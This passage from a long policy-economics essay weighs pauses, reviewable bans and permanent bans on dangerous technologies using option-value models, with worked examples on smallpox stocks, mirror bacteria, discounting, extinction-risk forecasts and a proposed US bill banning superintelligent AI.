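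The assessor must also decide how far gains to some people can make up for losses to others, and whether there are things nobody may do to a person even to save more options, as Nozick believed. Heitzig and Potham's measure has six settings that they call normative. One, ξ, controls how strongly the measure protects the people with the least power. Suppose one person who can choose between two sure goals loses that choice. If up to 2^ξ − 1 other people start with the same amount of power, no gain to them can make up for the loss. That means one other person if ξ is 1, and seven if ξ is 3. If the measure simply added up everyone's power, a large enough gain to one person could make up for it. The assessor should choose such settings before seeing which bans they favour, because choosing them afterwards would again let the verdict determine the calculation.

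## Probabilities, learning and the choice between a pause and a permanent ban

The break-even formula treats the hazard as known, but a government considering a ban rarely knows it. The technology might be deadly or harmless, and a few years of research might show which. A permanent ban would prevent the government from using the results, but allowing the technology until they arrive may mean acting too late.

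Sunstein calls these approaches "act, then learn" and "wait and learn", and a concern about irreversible harm can support either. The argument for waiting goes back to a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about whether to log a virgin redwood forest. Logging the forest is irreversible, so if the forest's value is uncertain, it is worth giving something up to wait for better information.

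The judge Richard Posner used similar reasoning to argue for acting early on climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so modest cuts now give us the option of stopping the warming more cheaply later. Sunstein agrees, although the unrecoverable cost of the cuts counts against acting early. Fisher thought theory alone could not show whether spending on climate change should come sooner or later.

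The same is true of a ban on a dangerous technology. Allowing the technology could lead to an irreversible disaster, but banning it permanently could irreversibly destroy something valuable.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have two measures of the value of keeping a decision open. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the difference with a two-period model. A decision-maker can carry out an irreversible project now or wait to decide until the second period, when the uncertainty is gone.

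In one of Traeger's examples, the project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. If results in the second period count 0.9 times as much as results now, the expected values are as follows.

| Course of action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry out the project now | 1 |
| Wait, learn, and carry it out only if it will pay | 1.35 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and carry it out anyway | 0.9 |
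| Never carry it out | 0 |

The **quasi-option value** is what learning is worth to someone who waits. Here it is 1.35 − 0.9, or 0.45. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. The OECD stresses in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that this value requires a chance to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

The **Dixit-Pindyck option value**, named after the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the net value of being allowed to wait. It is the best result available to someone who can wait, minus the best available to someone who must decide now or never. Here it is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35.

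The two measures can give different impressions when delay makes results less valuable. If later results count for only 0.6 as much, waiting and learning is worth 0.9, which is less than the 1 from acting now. The quasi-option value is still 0.3, because learning would help anyone who did wait, but the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, because acting now is better. So showing that there is more to learn about a dangerous technology is not enough to show that a ban should wait.

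### When both delay and action are irreversible

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a case in which both acting and waiting cause irreversible losses. A government can end the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the annual damage per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%.

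An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours acting now, because the government would spend $2 billion to avoid $2.5 billion of damage. But the government could also wait ten years and act only if the damage rises to $30 a ton. Pindyck compares the costs and benefits of acting now rather than waiting.

- **The opportunity cost is $1.330 billion.** A government that waits spends the money later, and only half the time. The saving is 2 × (1 − ½e^(−0.04 × 10)), in billions of dollars.
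- **The opportunity benefit is $1.243 billion.** Of this, $0.824 billion is damage from pollution emitted during the ten years. The other $0.419 billion is damage from later emissions, which continue if the figure falls to $10 and the government never acts.

Waiting is therefore better by $87 million. If the pollutant decays by only 1% a year, each ton does damage for longer and the opportunity benefit rises to $1.492 billion. The cost of acting now does not change, so acting now is better by $162 million.

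Greater uncertainty favours waiting. If the damage will change to either nothing or $40 a ton, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. Only the good outcome affects the value of waiting, because in the bad outcome the government ends the emissions in year ten anyway. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

Pindyck also lets the government reverse its policy in year ten and recover part of the cost. If it can recover 90%, acting now is worth $98 million more than waiting. Below 62.5%, the right to reverse is worthless because even the lower damage would exceed the amount recovered. By the same equations, acting now becomes better than waiting once the government can recover about 75%.

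This is a good argument for pauses. A pause gives up some options for a few years and then returns most of them, while a permanent ban returns none. So the case for acting before the facts are known can be strong for a pause and weak for a ban, even when both address the same danger.

### When nobody survives to learn

Both economists assume that the decision-maker still exists in the second period. The good news principle depends on this because it holds only if bad news arrives in time to act on it. With an option that could cause extinction, the first bad news may be the disaster itself, when it is too late to act.

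In another of Pindyck's models, the government can act at any time and the pollutant never decays. With the main settings, the government should wait until the expected benefits of acting are more than twice the cost. Waiting makes sense in this model even though the damage is completely irreversible, because each year of delay adds only a little to the pollution. An extinction-level option, by contrast, can destroy everything in a single year.

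The option account from earlier sections can show the effect. Suppose people have 1,000 options a year, a ban removes 100 of them, and the discount factor is 0.99. There is a 25% chance that the technology is dangerous, with a hazard of 1% a year, and a 75% chance that it is harmless. Ten years of research will show which. A permanent ban gives a discounted total of 90,000 options. Allowing the technology during the research, and banning it only if it proves dangerous, gives about 95,700. Banning it during the research, and lifting the ban if it proves harmless, gives about 96,800.

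At that hazard, research is valuable whether or not the technology is closed in the meantime. But if the dangerous version has a hazard of 20% a year, leaving it open during the research gives only about 78,300, which is much worse than a permanent ban. The research would still show whether the technology is dangerous, but if it is, there is only about an 11% chance that anyone would survive until the research ended. Closing the technology during the research still gives 96,800.

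People also can't learn much by leaving the technology open and watching what happens. A technology with a 1% chance of disaster each year would cause no disaster in ten years about nine times out of ten, so an uneventful decade is weak evidence that it is safe. Better evidence has to come from studying how the technology could cause harm, ideally while it is closed.

### Pauses, review dates and permanent bans

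A pause ends on a fixed date unless governments renew it, whereas a ban with a review date continues until they lift it. A permanent ban makes no provision for reopening, and governments may try to make reopening impossible by destroying equipment and records.

If the research is sure to succeed, a pause and a ban with a review date work equally well. They differ when the research is inconclusive, because then the pause lapses and the ban continues. The table uses the example above, with a hazard of 1% a year if the technology is dangerous, and shows the net option account compared with leaving the technology open permanently.

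| Policy | Research always gives an answer | Half the time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open during the research | +8,100 | +4,100 | 0 |
| Ten-year pause | +9,200 | +4,700 | +200 |
| Ban with a review after ten years | +9,200 | +5,800 | +2,400 |
| Permanent ban | +2,400 | +2,400 | +2,400 |

A pause does far better than a permanent ban if people are likely to learn what they need to know while it lasts. If they learn nothing, a pause of T years earns only a share of the permanent ban's gain, equal to 1 − γ^T. A ten-year pause earns about 10%, and a 69-year pause earns half. A pause can also earn most of the credit without any discovery about the hazard if the danger is temporary, as it would be if governments needed only ten years to build defences.

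In this table a ban with a review date is never worse than a permanent one, because the example assumes that governments never reopen a dangerous technology. In practice they might, either by mistake or under pressure from people who would profit from it. With a 25% chance that the technology is dangerous, the review is worth having unless the chance of wrongly reopening a dangerous technology is above about 75%. If people are already 95% sure of the danger, a 1.3% chance of that mistake is enough to make the permanent ban better, because the review is so unlikely to find the technology safe. A permanent ban therefore suits dangers that people already understand well.

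Keeping the option to resume using a technology has drawbacks too. It may mean storing the dangerous thing itself, which could escape or which someone could steal. A long pause may also become a permanent ban without anyone deciding it should, as the people who know how to use the technology retire.

### The last stocks of smallpox virus

Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy one such store, the live smallpox virus that two laboratories still hold under the supervision of the World Health Organization (WHO). The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. In 1996 it set a date for destroying the stocks, then repeatedly postponed it to allow more research, as Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* recounts. One of the resolutions postponing destruction, *Smallpox eradication* (2002), allowed "further,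 temporary, retention" on the understanding that the research would have a time limit.

In 2011, according to the newspaper Dawn, about 20 countries, including Iran, Malaysia and Thailand, demanded that the virus stocks be destroyed immediately. The European Union, Canada and China were among those that supported continuing the research before setting a date. A Malaysian diplomat said there was no longer any scientific reason to keep the virus. The Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but did not set a date.

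People who want to keep the virus rely on quasi-option value. They argue that destruction is final, research may still produce something useful, and governments can always destroy the stocks next year. But this argument works equally well at every review as long as anything remains to be learned. To decide whether to wait, governments also have to consider the chance that the virus escapes during each further delay, and whether the research is still producing much.

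The evidence on that last point is mixed. The People's Health Movement (PHM) wants the stocks destroyed and cites WHO's own advisory committee, which judged in 2019 that developing safer vaccines required no live virus beyond that used in studies it had already approved. But the committee still advises keeping the virus for other research, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The Assembly agreed in 2024, citing preparedness for smallpox and the response to mpox, a related disease, and it plans another review. Meanwhile, WHO inspects the laboratories every two years, and it visited the American one in April and May 2026.

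Destroying the stocks has also become less final. In a 2019 history of the dispute, WHO notes that advances in synthetic biology have made it possible to create the virus anew. Destruction would therefore remove less of the danger than before, but it would also give up less, since researchers could recreate the virus in an emergency. It is not obvious whether the benefit or the loss has shrunk more.

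### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria do not exist yet, whereas the smallpox decision is about whether to destroy something that does. They would be made of mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes the concern that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them. If so, they could infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment.

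In December 2024, 38 scientists said nobody should create such organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This ban would have no review date, but it could be lifted if people who wanted to lift it supplied that evidence. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting in February 2025, according to an article in Think Global Health by some of the organisers of the effort.

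Banning mirror bacteria appears to give up little of value. WHO sees few benefits in them beyond satisfying curiosity, and thinks chemists could make enough mirror-image molecules for medicines without them. Research on those molecules could continue, because they are not the focus of concern. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes more hopes for the organisms, including more stable medicines and long-term information storage. If WHO is right, the ban would remove very few options, so even a small chance of catastrophe would justify it.

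Closing the option early would also be less disruptive. WHO estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and according to Think Global Health, no known scientist has the long-term goal of creating it. Few people would therefore have to abandon work or investments. Waiting a year or two would add little immediate danger, since nobody can make the organisms yet. But the UN's scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to make them was growing, BBC Science Focus reports, and once it exists a ban may be much harder to enforce.

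People can learn more while the closure holds. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports one scientist's complaint that the original risk assessment said too little about how the immune system might respond and which existing drugs might help. Researchers can study both questions without making the bacteria. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that it may now be possible to detect mirror life, which would help with enforcement and early warning but would not provide a treatment for infection. Some of the uncertainty may last as long as the ban does, because the most direct test of the danger would be to create the organisms.

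In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy against research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Under the policy, such research should not happen in any circumstances, but officials must review the rules at least every four years, so in practice it is a ban with a review date. Stopping privately funded work would need further legislation. As of September, no government had outlawed mirror-life research by statute and scientists were divided about it, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

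Most of the criticism concerns the rest of the policy. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. An assessor should account separately for the ban on mirror organisms and the wider restrictions, because the ban could easily show a gain while the restrictions show a loss, and a combined total would hide this.

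### Very small probabilities

If a closure removes few enough options, it will show a gain in an expected count even when the chance of extinction is very small. Suppose people will have 1,000 options a year for a million years, with no discounting. An experiment has some chance of killing everyone at the start, and a ten-year pause on 100 options would give people time to make it safe. The pause removes 1,000 option-years out of a billion, so it shows a gain if the chance of extinction is above one in a million. If the future lasts a billion years, the threshold falls to one in a billion.

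A long future lets a tiny chance of extinction justify a closure only if the closure is temporary or removes a tiny share of options. A permanent ban on the same 100 options as the ten-year pause removes a tenth of future options however long the future is, so it breaks even only if the chance of extinction is at least 10%. Discounting also limits the effect of a long future. With a discount factor of 0.99, the pause breaks even at a chance of about 1%.

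Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh a near-certain smaller one. There are serious arguments for fanaticism, though many people find it absurd. One is that intuition is a poor guide to tiny chances of enormous outcomes. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) supports special precautions against catastrophes partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.

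The obvious alternative, ignoring very small probabilities, also has absurd results. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero. Under that rule, a laboratory could run 1,000 experiments, each with a one in a million chance of ending humanity, and ignore the danger every time, although the total risk would be about one in 1,000. The rule could be applied to the whole programme instead, but then somebody would have to decide what counts as one programme, and that decision can be as arbitrary as the division of options.

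Another argument proceeds by small steps. It seems reasonable to exchange a certain number of future options for a 99% chance of ten times as many, and just as reasonable to then accept a slightly lower chance of ten times as many again. After 1,000 exchanges, people have about one chance in 23,000 of an unimaginably large future and will otherwise have nothing. Anyone who rejects that result has to refuse one of the exchanges, but none looks much worse than the one before. Critics can answer that refusing one somewhat arbitrarily is still better than gambling away nearly every chance of having a future.

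Capping the number of options counted, as is often suggested, makes this example worse. If the future holds more options than the cap with or without the pause, the pause appears to remove none, so any chance of extinction would justify it.

The most practical criticism is that a ban usually has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe as well as a tiny chance of preventing one. A ban on some pathogen research might have a two in a million chance of preventing extinction and a three in a million chance of causing it by blocking a vaccine. The ban would then do more harm than good in expectation, but no evidence is precise enough to distinguish those two figures. Sunstein's 2006 article makes the related point that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

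Evidence that a closure lowers the probability of a catastrophe therefore matters more than how small that probability is. Biologists have described how mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to think of a comparable way that not creating them could. The effect of a broad ban on pathogen research is less certain, because the same research can produce both dangers and defences. When the evidence is that uncertain, a short, narrow closure is easier to justify than a permanent one, because people lose less if the estimate is wrong.

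## How far ahead the account looks

A permanent ban removes the same options every year, but the loss it prevents grows with time because, without the ban, the disaster would be increasingly likely to have already happened. An assessor who looks further ahead will therefore judge the ban more favorably.

Suppose the assessor counts T years, gives them equal weight and ignores everything later. In the basic model, people have (n − k) × T option-years with the ban and n × (1 − (1 − h)^T) / h without it. These are equal when

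k/n = 1 − (1 − (1 − h)^T) / (hT)

With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the break-even share is as follows.

| Years counted | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 90% |

The ban on 100 of 1,000 options loses about 5,200 option-years over a century and gains about 268,000 over a thousand years. It breaks even at about 215 years. Until about year 105, people can expect fewer options each year than they would have had without the ban, so early generations lose options for the benefit of later ones. A closure that removed 90% of all options would break even over 10,000 years, but people would be worse off for the first 2,300.

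Discounting works much like a shorter horizon. At the same hazard, the break-even share is 0.9% with a discount factor of 0.9, 9% with 0.99 and 50% with 0.999. The weights in these accounts add up to 10, 100 and 1,000 years, respectively. A discounted account is more favorable to bans than an undiscounted one that stops after the same number of years, because it still gives some weight to distant years, by which time the loss is more likely to have happened.

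With no discounting and no end date, almost any closure can pass. If people start with 1,000 options and nobody removes the danger, they can expect a total of one million option-years, however long the account runs. A closure that removed the danger but left them a single option would exceed that total after a million years. With a hazard of one in a billion, the same thing would happen later.

This result depends on the closure ending the danger completely and permanently, on there being no other danger, and on certainty that the danger is real. If there is a 50% chance that the technology is harmless, the break-even share never rises above 50%, because there is then a 50% chance that people would have kept all their options forever without the ban.

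### Whether later options should count for less

An assessor can avoid the endless account by giving later options less weight simply because they are later, which economists call pure time preference. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes that moral philosophers largely agree in rejecting any such preference. This is because even an annual discount factor of 0.99 makes an option that someone will have in 500 years count about 1/150 as much as the same option today, though that person would value it no less.

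One argument for discounting is that not discounting asks too much of people now. There may be so many future people that tiny gains to each of them would outweigh large and certain losses to everyone alive. Some economists add that public policy should respect the impatience people actually show, but doing so would rule out most bans. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an average discount rate of about 33% a year in experiments and a typical rate of about 5% in models of whole economies. At a hazard of 0.1%, the break-even shares for these rates would be about 0.3% and 2%.

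Mogensen thinks philosophers may have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on a person's relationship to those affected. Parents, for example, may give their own children's interests extra weight, and people may similarly owe more to the next generation than to remote descendants. Derek Parfit objected that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms. His objection is especially serious here because the harm is the death of everyone.

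As a compromise, the discount could level off so that an option in the far future always keeps, say, 1% of its present weight, but any fixed minimum brings back the endless account, because 1% of an infinite total is still infinite. An assessor mainly worried about the burden on people now could instead directly limit how much a closure may take from them, which would avoid treating their descendants' freedom as less important.

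Someone who cares equally about every generation should still discount the future for the chance that nobody will be alive, because that discount is a forecast. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person discounts for both their own death and human extinction, while a family whose births replace its deaths discounts only for extinction. An assessor who counts humanity's options should also discount only for extinction, since one person's death does not end those options.

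### Other dangers

Even an assessor with no time preference has to allow for dangers the ban does not affect. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect as adding that risk to the discount rate. So if other dangers have a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, the break-even share for a hazard of 0.1% is 9%, as it was with a discount factor of 0.99. That is roughly the technology's share of the total danger, 0.1 out of 1.1. An assessor who chose 0.99 to allow for other dangers and then entered them separately would count them twice.

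Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the less reason people have to invest in preventing it. In an option account, this is true of threats that the closure leaves in place, but a greater threat from the banned technology makes a complete ban easier to justify.

*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, develops the point about other dangers. In its simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk r of extinction, so the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries. That is four centuries if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f centuries whatever r is, because a higher r means more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel. Even eliminating all risk for N centuries is worth only N centuries.

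Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. The conflict remains even if each century is better than the last. If value grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50 times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but only half the value of the present century when the risk is 20%.

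The effect on practical estimates can be large. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reworks a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. In one of their models, each year of life saved costs between $31 and $1,600. When Thorstad adds other dangers, bringing the total risk to 20% a century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. If the programme lowers the risk for only one century, the cost is at least $60,000. However, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures barely change if the total risk is 1% a century and the programme's effect lasts.

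The calculation for the ten-year pause in the previous section needs the same correction. The pause seemed worthwhile for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, but only on the assumption that nothing else threatened the next million years. If other dangers pose a 1% risk each year, the pause must have about a 1% chance of preventing extinction to be worthwhile.

### If the danger is temporary

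Thorstad thinks the best reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high but will soon fall very low. Much then depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

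The table applies this idea to a permanent ban on a technology with a hazard of 0.1% a year. Other dangers add 1% a year during the dangerous period and 0.01% a year afterwards, and there is no discounting.

| Length of the dangerous period | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% |
| 500 years | 43% |
| 1,000 years | 9.4% |
| It never ends | 9.0% |

*Time of perils*, an encyclopedia-style entry, reports Carl Shulman's view that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. Thorstad replies that natural disasters are a small part of the risk. Toby Ord, who believes the present risk is high, puts the natural risk for the next century at one in 10,000 and the total at one in six. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but less against an engineered disease that travellers could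 carry.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that new technology causes most of the risk, and that safety research can create new dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one towards Earth. Countries may also leave the spending to one another, because everyone benefits from safety no matter who pays.

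These objections make a short dangerous period less likely but do not rule it out, and a small chance of one can matter a great deal. With a 10% chance that the period lasts 100 years and a 90% chance that it never ends, the break-even share in the example is about 74%. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but acknowledges that this is only a subjective judgement.

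The reply also objects to using one fixed rate. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

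A constant rate also fits some dangers badly. Nuclear war stays possible for as long as the weapons exist, but other dangers may come from a transition that people go through once. If nobody knows whether a catastrophe is possible at all, the uncertainty is about a single fact that stays the same from year to year, so it is not a new risk each year.

This argument applies to the banned technology too, so defenders of a ban cannot use it only where it helps them. Over 10,000 years, a hazard known to be 0.1% a year gives a break-even share of 90%. If the technology is equally likely to be harmless or to have a hazard of 0.2% a year, the average hazard is still 0.1%, but the break-even share is only 47.5%.

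### Closures that erode

A long horizon favours a ban only if the ban lasts. In the undiscounted account of 10,000 years, a permanent ban on 100 of 1,000 options gains about eight million option-years. If the ban lapses after 50 years and the danger returns, the gain is about 45,000. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar point about a one-year pause in science. If humanity has to survive a dangerous period before it can be safe, the pause only delays that period by a year.

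Credit should therefore stop when the protection ends, though the restrictions may continue. Knowledge of how to build the technology may spread to people who ignore the law, while everyone else still obeys it. The table shows the difference for a ban on 50 of 1,000 options, with a hazard of 0.1% and a discount factor of 0.99.

| What happens to the ban | Net option account |
|---|---|
| It works for ever | +4,010 |
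| It lapses after 50 years and people get the 50 options back | +1,580 |
| It stops protecting anyone after 50 years, but the restrictions remain | −1,170 |

International bans have proved fragile recently. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left it, the last of them in February 2026, and that Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production. New START also expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) points out that this left the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their long-range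 nuclear weapons for the first time in decades.

The countries that left the landmine treaty border Russia and are preparing for a possible Russian attack. This suggests that a ban may fail when people are most tempted to use what it forbids. If so, an assessor who assumes the same chance of a lapse every year would give the ban too much credit.

Domestic laws seem to last longer. *How long do policy changes matter* summarises research by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff on more than 800 policies that narrowly passed or failed in US state referendums since 1900. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so comparing them shows the effect of passing. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

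Policies can last a century, but about half of those still in force would probably have been there anyway. MichaelA (2023) points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that an action's effect can fade either because things drift back to how they were or because the same change would have come later without it. Both kinds of fading reduce the credit a ban gets.

State referendums may be a poor guide to a ban on a deadly technology, because a state can enforce its own laws, while a country can leave a treaty and a single defector may be enough to cause a disaster. Freitas-Groff also notes that technological change may make a policy irrelevant, for instance if people find another way to deal with a danger. That would be a good outcome, but the ban should earn no credit for the years after it, and any restrictions still in force would only be a loss.

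### Whether later people could use their options

All these calculations assume that people in a thousand years could make good use of their options. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* disputes this because the people able to correct mistakes would probably not control the worst futures. Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted there, adds that settlements around distant stars might be too far apart to act together, even if they agreed on what to do. One commenter distrusts even careful human reflection, since people might use their freedom to punish outsiders or take terrible risks.

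Lukas Gloor, one of the critics, still thinks that preserving later choices makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Later people will know more, and they may find that today's views about which futures are bad were mistaken. Even a world run by thoughtful people would also have some harm left to prevent. Another commenter points out that the objection applies only to the claim that survival keeps options open, not to other ways of preserving choice, such as preventing a dictatorship.

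An assessor can include the objection by treating a permanent loss of control as another danger. If options under a lasting tyranny are valued at zero, a 1% yearly chance of such a tyranny reduces the credit for preventing extinction as much as a 1% yearly chance of extinction from another cause. The break-even share in the undiscounted example is then 9% again. The ban may also affect the chance of tyranny. If the power needed to enforce the ban adds 0.1 percentage points a year to that risk, it cancels the benefit of removing a 0.1% risk of extinction, and people lose the banned options for no net benefit.

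## When forecasts are disputed or self-serving

The credit for a ban depends on a forecast of what would have happened without it, and forecasters can disagree widely. Suppose one forecaster puts a technology's annual hazard at 0.00001 and another puts it at 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the break-even share is 0.1% on the low forecast and 50% on the high one. A ban on 100 of 1,000 options would lose about 9,900 discounted option-years if the low forecast is right and gain about 39,700 if the high one is.

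An assessor who trusts both forecasters equally still has to decide whether to average the expected option-years or the hazards. Without a ban, people can expect about 99,900 option-years on the low forecast and 50,250 on the high one. The average is about 75,100, which gives a break-even share of 25%. Averaging the hazards instead gives about 0.005 a year and a break-even share of 33%.

Averaging the totals is right if the hazard is fixed but unknown, because the uncertainty is not a new risk each year. People then have about a 50% chance of surviving 500 years, nearly all of it from the possibility that the low forecast is correct. Averaging the hazards instead gives only 8%, and would be right if chance decided anew each year which forecaster was correct.

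Equal weights are also a choice. The ban on 100 options breaks even if the high forecast deserves a weight of about 20%, so the assessor only needs to think it reasonably plausible. Someone who dislikes averaging figures a thousandfold apart might instead use the geometric mean of the hazards, which is about 0.0003. The break-even share is then only 3%, and the ban fails. The geometric mean may be a reasonable single guess at the hazard, but it does not give the expected number of options for someone who thinks either forecaster could be right.

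### How far forecasts of extinction differ

Forecasts of extinction caused by AI differ by at least this much. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones.

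Hadshar and the institute report forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. If the risk is the same every year and continues after 2100, these forecasts imply hazards of about 0.005% and 0.04% a year, and break-even shares of about 0.5% and 4%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion left both groups roughly where they had started, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest this happened because people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon.

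AI researchers gave higher figures in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. In one question, the group asked for the probability, with no time limit, that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

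In a newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, asked experts about a less extreme event. They forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They answered in May and June 2026, once assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The table also includes the audience of a Harvard event, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

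| Who answered | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
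| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or disempowerment | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |

The figures for 2026 are chances of a catastrophe, not of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe on that scale, four times their figure for extinction, and the superforecasters' figures had a similar ratio. If the ratio still held, the panel's 10% would suggest a 2–3% chance of extinction, though that is only a guess.

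Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. People who go to an event about existential risk from AI are likely to be worried about it already. The wording of the questions may matter too. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, but he refused after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already expect a catastrophe. If researchers who shared this objection also declined, the published average is too high. Well-known individuals disagree more than the groups do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

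These answers are easiest to use for a danger that will either strike soon or never. If a ban would remove the danger entirely, the break-even share equals the probability of disaster. For the AI researchers, that is 5% by the median and 16.2% by the mean, so a ban that removed a tenth of all options would pass only if the assessor used the mean. An assessor who gave every researcher equal weight should use the mean, for the same reason that averaging the two forecasters' totals was right. But the mean depends heavily on the minority who gave very high answers, and the assessor may have good reasons to trust them less.

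### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. An agency would supervise the destruction of any such system. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to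 20 years, and the United States would seek agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

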